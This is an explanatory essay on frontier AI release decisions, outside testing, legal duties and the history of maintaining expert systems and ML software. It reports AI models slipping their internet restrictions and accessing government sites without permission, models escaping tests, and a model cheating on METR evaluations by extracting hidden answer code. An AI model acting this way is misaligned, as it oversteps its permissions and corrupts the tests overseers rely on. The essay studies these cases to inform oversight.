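OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time. The week before, it had paused training of its most capable models after one of them found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company's new monitoring flagged the incident within 15 minutes. GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI was also investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. In the week of the cancellation, OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed four Australian government websites without permission. One of these breaches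 happened in June, but OpenAI did not tell Australia until September, in an email to a public mailbox (The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*).

Florida had sued OpenAI in June, claiming that it knowingly released unsafe products. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, now asked the court for an injunction to stop the company from developing new models without further safeguards. Political attention was also unusually high. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. The heads of several AI companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation.

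Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to release it. He also said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared might not remove the cause.

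The cancellation did not hold OpenAI back for long. By 23 November, eight weeks later, three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, had posted a paper whose main ideas they credited to the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A company loses much less by withholding one version in a series that changes every few weeks than by giving up a product, so the case does not show what OpenAI would do if a safety problem put a whole generation of models at risk.

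### Anthropic's six-week delay

Much of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed legislation, but it also announced three steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable, but could use it immediately for research on safety, security and alignment.

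Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*). The company had moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). In six weeks, a hundred people can do what would take one person more than 11 years, so even a short delay could be useful.

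Its effect on the pace of AI is much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive if one pre-training run started six weeks late while all other research continued. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, made the estimate with their computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. The median estimate was two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. Researchers can presumably keep improving their methods while they wait, so the postponed run starts from a better design and recovers most of the lost time.

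| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait for each new model, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model and interrupt the process of using each model to help build the next. The estimate for the longer wait is based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All the results depend on the group's highly uncertain assumptions about how fast AI research can accelerate, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than any single number. Whether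 Anthropic keeps the 14-day wait matters more for slowing AI down than the six weeks do, but the six weeks matter more to anyone worried about theft of the next model.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic's delay was much of a sacrifice. Outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when training starts. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in an investor document on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. In the meantime, it released the products that earned money as usual, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two further models on 9 November. However, Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

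The investor document can also support Anthropic's account. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the company probably did postpone something. It also warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow it down relative to competitors. The share price is little help in judging the cost. It rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but some funds had to buy shares that day because a major stock index was adding the company.

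In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had criticised Amodei's September essay on similar grounds. He noted that Amodei was worried about commercial incentives, but not enough to delay the company's stock market listing, and that independent monitoring is weak without serious penalties. The listing went ahead on 19 November, raising $81 billion and making Amodei answerable to many new shareholders.

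### Whether criteria bind without public pressure

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 is the best evidence that release criteria can work without pressure from a scandal. The company was not certain that Claude Opus 4 could help a novice build a biological weapon, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards in its policy. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters, which it found it could apply at reasonable cost. But the criterion required extra work on safeguards, which is easier for a company to accept than cancelling a launch, and Anthropic still released the model.

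In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, before the summer's incidents became public. Amodei later wrote that holding it back had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. The decision is evidence that developers sometimes hold back without a scandal to prompt them. It is weaker evidence that release criteria restrain them, because Anthropic said at the time that its policy had not required the restriction. The decision depended on the managers' judgement, so different managers could have decided otherwise.

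GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of failed tests leading to a cancelled release. OpenAI could identify what had become worse, and the model had not been involved in the known attacks. But months earlier, the company's executives had reportedly put the schedule ahead of employees' security warnings. The lawsuit and the investigations made a failure after release far more expensive, so a company that cared only about profit might also have cancelled. This one case can't show whether OpenAI cancelled because of the test results or the outside pressure, and both may have contributed. OpenAI might not have known that the model had regressed without the tests, and its leaders might have accepted a slightly less honest model if they had not been under pressure.

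The public record is also incomplete. Developers rarely announce that they have dropped a version nobody was expecting, so there may have been earlier, unreported cancellations. If OpenAI published its thresholds before testing and later listed the versions that failed, outsiders could check whether it also stops releases the public doesn't know about. For now, there is fairly good evidence that release criteria lead to extra safeguards, but only weak evidence that they stop profitable releases without outside pressure.

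If the insurer's contract makes payment depend on the acceptance test, its head of claims can refuse the assistant and leave the software firm to bear the cost of the delay. But the people a frontier model might harm have no such contract with its developer.

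## Outside testers and legal duties

The people a frontier model might harm have to rely on others to check the developer's work. Some of these checks come from outside testers, whom the developer chooses and invites. Laws also apply, but most only require the developer to publish documents and report incidents. Outsiders rarely have formal power to stop a release, though in June 2026 a developer delayed one at the US government's request.

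### From agreement to publication

Outside tests start with a contract, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts the company uses. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. Whatever they learn from an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, and they may publish it only with written approval. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers and says that no payment depends on the results. The research group METR accepts free access to models but no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

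The two sides then agree on what the testers will do. Some testers use their own methods to investigate questions such as whether the model can carry out a cyberattack. Others are experts who try the model on problems from their field. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to invent biological scenarios and rate how much the model would help a novice.

Outsiders can also review the developer's tests instead of running new ones. OpenAI used outside reviewers this way for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and retrain. The company tested the models by retraining them as a criminal might, and few outsiders have the equipment to do that. Over several weeks it shared its methods and results with the reviewers, and it changed the final procedure after their comments. This is good evidence that outsiders can improve a test, but it doesn't show that the reviewers changed the decision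 to release.

Next, the developer supplies a version of the model, with or without its safeguards. This choice can greatly change the test results. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 60% of dangerous questions, but a filter blocks 99% of them. Someone testing the filtered version gets a useful answer 0.6% of the time and might conclude that the model has little dangerous knowledge. A criminal who finds a way around the filter gets useful answers 60% of the time. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers therefore often supply models with reduced or no safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

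The model version may also change during the test. METR received an early copy of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second copy was the final one. A day later it warned that a bug might have affected that copy and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published the final one on 19 November. The evaluation took two weeks, but METR collected most of the published results after the warning, in at most a week.

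OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff then had to approve the report. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the report as formal oversight. Some results never become public. When a member of the British parliament asked which companies' models the UK AI Security Institute had tested before release, a minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

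### How long testers get

Most of the times in the table come from a list in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model researched the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so the smaller details may be wrong.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
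| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | At most 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
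| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Some of these figures give the length of access and others the length of the work. The two can differ because a tester who receives a model seven days before launch may spend part of that time connecting it to the tests. Many developers do not disclose how much time testers get, so the table may not be typical. Still, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also finds that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

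With so little time, testers can use basic prompting to find obvious weaknesses and some of a model's abilities, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Money also limits testers, and the UK institute has warned that cheaper tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

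Even with good access, a test may give no clear answer. METR (2026) had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, to a "railfree" version that presumably lacked safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

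| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores OpenAI shared. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had also relied on assurances it did not verify, such as OpenAI's statement that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. An outside tester's conclusion may therefore depend on the developer's evidence and honesty.

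Another week might have let METR write tasks that were harder to cheat on. It would not have solved what METR considers a more serious problem, that future models may learn to behave badly without the developer's monitoring detecting it. An outsider can check for this only with deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR piloted the first assessment of this kind in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a separate exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable models they were using internally. METR (2026) now thinks that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for detecting misaligned models than testing one model at its release. That seems right for harm that begins inside the company, as it did when OpenAI's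 models escaped from their tests. But regular assessments may not be tied to a particular launch, and a developer could release several models between one assessment and the next.

### Whether outsiders can delay a release

Outside testers usually have no vote in release decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists outside assessments among several kinds of evidence that went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided which safeguards the release needed. One tester, Apollo Research, received a first copy of the model on 24 January and a second two days later. It expected suitable experiments to take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment, according to a passage miclchen quotes from the same document. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without one.

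METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release. A review this late can't affect the launch, but it can improve the next report.

Governments have more influence. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The system covers models whose hacking ability is above a threshold that the National Security Agency sets using classified tests. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order states that it does not authorise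 any mandatory licence or clearance.

Developers soon had reason to doubt how voluntary this was. The same month, the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and no workable way to restrict access by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

The administration then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had approved. OpenAI did so, though Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company scheduled the wide release for 9 July, two weeks after news of the request. A White House official said the government had not given permission,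 because the law did not require any (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI was legally free to go ahead but would have taken a considerable risk after what had happened to Anthropic. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

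The public has little way to judge how demanding the government's tests are. The White House finalised the rules by early August but kept them confidential, and neither the government nor the developers have to publish results or say who took part (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The new system has also reduced the UK institute's access. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share three more models with the institute until American officials had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute has no legal right to demand access. British ministers have considered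 legislation, but had not announced mandatory testing by August (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

### The case for short windows

Developers have reasonable arguments for giving outsiders days instead of months to test a model. Many new models are small improvements on ones the same testers have already examined. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step beyond GPT-5 and could reuse most of its tests. Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so a tester who starts two months early will spend much of that time on versions nobody will use.

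Outside testing also creates a security risk, because each additional person with access to an unprotected model could leak it or lose control of it. RUSI (2026), a British defence research institute, held workshops on these risks and produced a matrix relating kinds of access to kinds of risk. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited a weakness in another organisation's service, because of a misconfiguration during testing by the security firm Irregular (eWeek). But OpenAI's models also escaped from the company's own tests, so keeping the work in-house is not obviously safer.

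These arguments support short windows more strongly for minor updates than for new kinds of model. AEF-1, an industry standard that miclchen quotes, makes a similar distinction and states that evaluators of substantially new systems often need at least 20 business days. Testers could start on an early version, prepare their methods, and use the last week to check whether the results still hold. Three working days with the final version may then be enough to detect a large change, but they are not enough to design a new experiment, as Apollo's decision shows.

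### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and of how far outsiders took part in it. The law does not require them to involve outsiders. It may not cover a developer that achieves similar abilities with less computing power.

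Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. If a model attacks another organisation's servers without hurting anybody, the attack may count only if the model also deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

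New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the same time, also requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance, according to the text quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

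The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on testing. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the text that miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* interprets this as a requirement to give evaluators that long for most evaluations, but the quoted wording is softer and allows exceptions.

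The code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. None of the windows in the table above reached 20 business days, including those after the code's publication in July 2025. A developer with a shorter window may still have complied by relying on an exception or on longer tests by others. But if the evaluators had to spend all 20 business days on the final version, a developer that now gives them eight days would have to wait nearly three weeks longer.

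| Duty | Where it applies | Effect on the release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | None, unless the framework itself calls for a delay |
| Publish a risk report by the day of release | California | Usually small, since the developer only has to finish the report |
| Report serious incidents | California, New York from 2027, EU code | None for a model already in use, but possibly some for the next one |
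| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois from 2028 | None directly |
| Give evaluators adequate time | EU code | Can add weeks |
| Use independent outside evaluators | EU code, with exceptions | Can add weeks |
| Release only if the risks are acceptable | EU code | Can stop a release, though the developer makes the judgement |

California's first duty could matter more than the table suggests, because a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. An employee who wants to delay a release can therefore cite a legal obligation as well as company policy. But the duty also gives developers a reason to promise less in the first place, and they can still rewrite the framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

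### Fines, liability and the calculation

A fine of $1 million is small for these companies. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year, the threshold for most of California's duties, takes in that much in about 18 hours. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about 11 days of revenue. A fine for failing to report also has more effect on whether a company reports a failure than on how hard it works to prevent one.

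Liability is different because the amount a company owes can grow with the harm. In the earlier release calculation, the company counted a saving of only $3,000 per fault and ignored the $6,000 of harm that each fault did to other people. If it expects courts to make it pay half of that harm, it saves another $3,000 per fault, for a total of $6,000. With testing costing $5,000 a day, it should then stop testing on day 20 × ln(5 × 6,000/5,000), or about day 36.

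| Share of the harm to others that the company expects to pay | Release day without competition | Release day with competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 22 | 0 |
| 10% | 26 | 0 |
| 50% | 36 | 8 |
| 100% | 44 | 16 |

The share depends on whether injured people find out what happened, can prove that the product caused it, and think a lawsuit is worth the cost. A claimant who is wrongly refused may never learn that an AI system made the mistake. If only one in ten such people gets compensation, liability adds four days of testing in this example, or none under strong competition.

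Incident reports could raise that share by showing people that their case was part of a pattern. California's reports will probably do little to show this directly, because the law exempts them from public records requests and the state publishes only anonymised summaries. Regulators can still use the reports to decide what to investigate, and a developer that expects an investigation has more reason to fix a fault before release.

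A duty to report can also discourage monitoring, because a company that detects more incidents has more to report and more to answer for. OpenAI found some unauthorised access only when it went back and looked. If regulators punish the developers that report the most incidents, they may reward those with the weakest monitoring. Illinois's auditors could help if they also checked whether a developer had the means to notice its incidents, but their job under the law is to audit compliance, and a company with poor monitoring might have few records that contradict its claim to have complied.

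## Maintaining deployed systems, from the 1980s to the 2010s

Developers have to fix the failures they notice for as long as people use the system. Digital learned how much work this takes from R1, which it called XCON once the program was running in its factories.

### XCON after 1980

Carnegie Mellon delivered about 750 of XCON's rules in 1980, and Digital set up a group to maintain them. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, most of the group were engineers with little knowledge of AI, and none of them knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over, and by then XCON had about 1,000 rules.

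The expert system XCON grew from about 2,000 rules in 1982 to 3,300 in November 1983, along with descriptions of 5,500 components, according to KubeDojo's *Chapter 21*, which summarises a 1984 account by Bachant and McDermott. Wright (1993) cites some estimates that it eventually had as many as 6,000 rules.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, broke down about 2,500 of the added rules by purpose.

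| Purpose of the new rules | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major refinements of what XCON already knew | Just under 40% | 1,000 |
| Minor improvements to its output | 10% | 250 |
| New types of computer | 35% | 875 |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables and placing racks on the floor | 15% | 375 |

About half of these rules added to what XCON could do, so much of what Digital called maintenance was expansion. The rest improved a program that had already passed its acceptance test.

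By 1986 Digital had put more than 50 person-years into developing the prototype, an average of about eight full-time people since early 1980. Problem reports still fell into the five classes from XCON's first year, but a specific person was now responsible for each class that needed a repair. When Digital added XSEL, a related program for sales staff, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, and the company had to train others. It eventually gave new maintainers a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

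Digital nearly cancelled XCON three times because of the prototype's mistakes, but by 1986 nobody doubted its success. Bobrow and colleagues report that it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders, a figure that includes any orders it configured incorrectly. Histories of XCON often put its accuracy at 95–98% by then. That would be a large improvement on the first year, when perhaps 76% of orders had no real fault, but the later figure means little unless we know how errors were counted.

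XCON could also become wrong without anyone editing it, because Digital kept changing its computers. According to Wright, the company estimated that 40–50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year. If its rules changed at the same rate, a version with 6,000 rules needed roughly ten rule changes every working day. Bobrow and colleagues describe maintenance as still expensive but well worth the money, because customers paid for a computer only once it worked, and a wrongly configured order could wait weeks for a missing part.

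### How a new rule could spoil old ones

XCON applied the most specific rule that matched the order. Suppose a general rule put a power supply in the next free space, and a developer added a rule that kept this space clear in cabinets with a new disk drive. The new rule would override the old one for every order that included the drive, even where the old placement had been right. The old rule would be unchanged, and testing the new rule alone would not reveal the error.

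The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of 750 rules has about 281,000 pairs, and a set of 3,500 has about 6.1 million. Digital limited conflicts mainly by dividing the job into subtasks, which the developers called contexts. One rule, for example, could apply only while XCON was putting a certain kind of module into a box. If 3,500 rules were spread evenly over 100 contexts, only about 60,000 pairs could compete directly. A rule could still do harm indirectly, by leaving a bad arrangement for the next subtask.

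Developers also split rules that proved too general, which kept many changes within one part of the program. They made changes in a version with good debugging tools and transferred them to the faster version that the factories used. XCON still performed well in 1987, but despite these measures it was becoming harder to change, so Digital created a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it.

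A firm that builds on a language model can copy Digital's system for problem reports. It can also limit each instruction to one subtask, for example by giving the model the rules on water damage only when the claim is about water. But it can't always trace a mistake to a sentence it wrote, whereas Digital's engineers could usually trace one to a rule or a component description.

### Checking rules without running them

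By the 1990s, researchers had developed several ways to check rule-based systems. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* distinguishes tests with a yes-or-no result, such as checking whether the rules contradict each other, from tests whose results someone has to interpret. For example, if a program handles 90% of test cases as expected, someone has to decide whether that is good enough.

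A *consistency check* looks for contradictions. Suppose the insurer had written its claims policy as rules, with one covering burst pipes and another excluding any damage reported after 30 days. A checking program would detect that both rules apply to a burst pipe reported after 40 days. It could also find redundant rules, such as one covering burst pipes in kitchens when another already covers all burst pipes.

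A *completeness check* looks for cases that no rule covers. Three yes-or-no facts about a claim have only eight combinations, so a computer can list the ones without a rule. Thirty such facts have more than a billion, so a check has to work on small groups of rules or leave out combinations that can't occur.

These checks are quick and need no expert, but they don't show whether a rule is correct. Rules that rejected every burst-pipe claim would still be consistent. A simple checker might also flag deliberate exceptions, such as many of XCON's specific rules.

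The most common method was *inspection*, in which an expert read the rules. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, considers it arguably the least reliable, partly because experts in medicine or engineering could not easily read a programming language. Developers also ran test cases, some chosen to cover what users had asked for and others to run every part of the rule base at least once. Experts often judged the answers.

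Researchers at the University of Minnesota compared some of these methods by planting faults in a system of 41 rules for manufacturing computer chips. A simple checking tool found only 38% of the faults planted in the specification and 27% of those planted in the design, while test cases prepared by hand found many more. The comparison disadvantaged the tool, which could only compare rules in pairs, and favored the test cases, because the system, unlike XCON, was small enough to test on every possible input.

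Consistency checks carry over only partly to AI products. Engineers can check the fixed code around a language model for contradictions, or ask another model to look for them in the written instructions, though it may miss some. They cannot check the language model's weights this way, because the weights do not contain separate statements to compare. Test cases judged by experts carry over almost unchanged and cost about as much as before.

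### What NASA and IBM found in practice

In the early 1990s, researchers at NASA and IBM surveyed people involved in about sixty expert-system projects, nearly three-quarters of them in aerospace. Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert report in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program* that 52% of the systems had no documented requirements. Without documented requirements, developers could hardly have shown that their systems worked as intended.

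Of the 70 respondents, 79% had expected their system to be at least as accurate as the human expert, but 62% estimated that it was less accurate than the expert and 75% that it was less accurate than expected. Still, 96% of those with an opinion thought it was at least as reliable as ordinary software. The survey relied on estimates, and 93% of respondents were developers, who were less critical than the few users.

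These teams spent an average of 24% of development time on testing, but 63% had trouble working out how much of the system their tests covered. In interviews, many developers said they had tried to write tests for all the important rules but had never measured whether those rules ran. They generally tested each rule as if it were independent, and apparently nobody tried to cover the interactions between rules.

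In the survey, 77% of respondents said that changes only occasionally caused unexpected behaviour, which seems to contradict Digital's experience. The surveyed systems took an average of 23 person-months to build, while more than 600 had gone into XCON, so there was much less in them to break. Developers who do not test interactions may also not notice when something breaks.

To improve matters, the researchers then taught NASA developers more than fifty techniques in a four-day workshop. When they contacted some of the students several weeks later, the most common answer was that the students had not yet had a chance to use any. The team next offered direct help to two projects, as French, Culbert and Hamilton describe in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*.

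One of these was a program that helped flight controllers notice electrical failures on the space shuttle. Its testing included about ten special cases, and the developers considered testing finished when the program passed them all. Passing ten cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, even if the cases are independent and typical. The researchers helped draft requirements and persuaded the team to count errors by severity over many hours of simulation, but their six to eight months ran out before formal testing began. In the other project, the design of the space station changed so much that no prototype got far enough to be checked for correctness.

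French and colleagues called the results moderately successful at best. They blamed the short engagement and the lack of any process requiring the teams to continue after the advisers left. The 2025 interviews with teams that build on language models found similar gaps, and most of those teams had no formal benchmark. Good methods had existed for decades, but teams need someone with the time and authority to use them every week.

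Many companies did not maintain their expert systems. Gill surveyed by telephone the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and found that most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by 1992, while about a third were still thriving. The important reasons for abandonment were managerial, including users who did not accept the system, developers who left, and a difficult move from development to maintenance. Poor technical performance and disappointing economic results did not seem to be the main causes. The survey covered only systems whose owners Gill could still find, so the true rate of abandonment may have been higher.

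### Error budgets at Google

Companies running large websites faced the same problem of continual change, though with ordinary software. In 2003 Google began building a team of software engineers, led by Ben Treynor Sloss, to run its services, and called the work *site reliability engineering*. Developers at such companies want to release new features quickly, while the people on call for failures would rather avoid changes. The manager with more influence can easily end up winning each dispute.

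*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes the *error budget* as a way to resolve the conflict between releasing quickly and keeping a service reliable. Product managers set a target for how much of the time, or for what share of requests, the service must work, and a monitoring system measures how well it does. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. Developers may release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, releases stop until the service is back within its target.

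For a target of 99.9% over 30 days, the calculation is

30 × 24 × 60 × (1 − 0.999) = 43.2 minutes

Suppose traffic is steady and a service has three incidents.

| Day | Incident | Budget used | Budget left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A new release stops the service for 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 31.2 minutes |
| 11 | Another release makes a quarter of requests fail for an hour | 15 minutes | 16.2 minutes |
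| 19 | A network fault stops the service for 18 minutes | 18 minutes | −1.8 minutes |

Releases stop on day 19. If the company always counts the previous 30 days, the first incident drops out of the count on day 33. That leaves 10.2 minutes in the budget, so developers may release again after losing two weeks. The developers did not cause the network fault, but Google counts such failures too, because users do not care who caused them and another bad release would make things worse.

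The two sides still have to argue about the target, but only once, before anyone knows which release it will affect. After that, developers who want to release often have a reason to test well, since their own failures can block their next launch. The budget also limits excessive caution. Someone using a phone with a patchy connection will not notice the difference between 99.99% and 99.999% reliability, so a team that never spends its budget could probably take more risks.

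Like any release criterion, the error budget rule needs a procedure for exceptions. The sample policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) allows security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults during a release freeze, and refers disputes to the chief technology officer. A company can also weaken the rule by lowering the reliability target just before an important launch. The logic of error budgets is sound, but the evidence that they work comes mostly from companies describing their own practice, without a comparison group.

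An error budget depends on counting failures, which is fairly easy when a server returns an error or nothing. But a language model can return a fluent wrong answer within a second, and the monitoring system will record it as a success. An error budget for the insurer's assistant would therefore need an agreed definition of a wrong payout and someone to look for them.

If the assistant handles 300 claims a day and the target is 98% correct, the budget for 30 days is 180 wrong payouts. If an experienced handler checks a random 300 of the month's 9,000 claims and finds six mistakes, the estimated total is 180, exactly the budget. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 80 to 390 wrong payouts, so the actual total may be less than half the budget or more than double it. The insurer would have to check about four times as many claims to halve the width of that interval.

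Failures also vary more in severity than minutes of website downtime do. Sending a customer's medical file to a stranger should not count as one of 180 permitted mistakes. The insurer could stop all releases after a single such case and use the budget for ordinary errors.

### Technical debt in machine learning

By the 2010s, companies were using machine learning to rank search results, choose advertisements and detect fraud. Most of these models were much smaller than today's language models. Each took a fixed set of inputs, called *features*, and produced a number, such as the probability that a claim was fraudulent.

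In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning systems were quick to build but expensive to maintain. *Technical debt* is a programmer's term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Machine learning systems have all the usual technical debt of software, plus kinds that an engineer can't find by reading the code.

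One difficulty in maintaining machine-learning systems is that their features are entangled. If a fraud model uses ten features and an engineer adds an eleventh, retraining can change the weight of all the others. Sculley and colleagues summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". XCON's developers had a similar problem, but they could look for the rule that had overridden another.

Technical debt also builds up when a team trains a second model to correct the first one's mistakes. If somebody then improves the first model, the second keeps correcting mistakes that no longer occur, and the whole system may get worse. Other teams can also start using a model's output without telling its owners. If the insurer's pricing department used the fraud score this way to set premiums, improving the fraud model could lead to strange prices.

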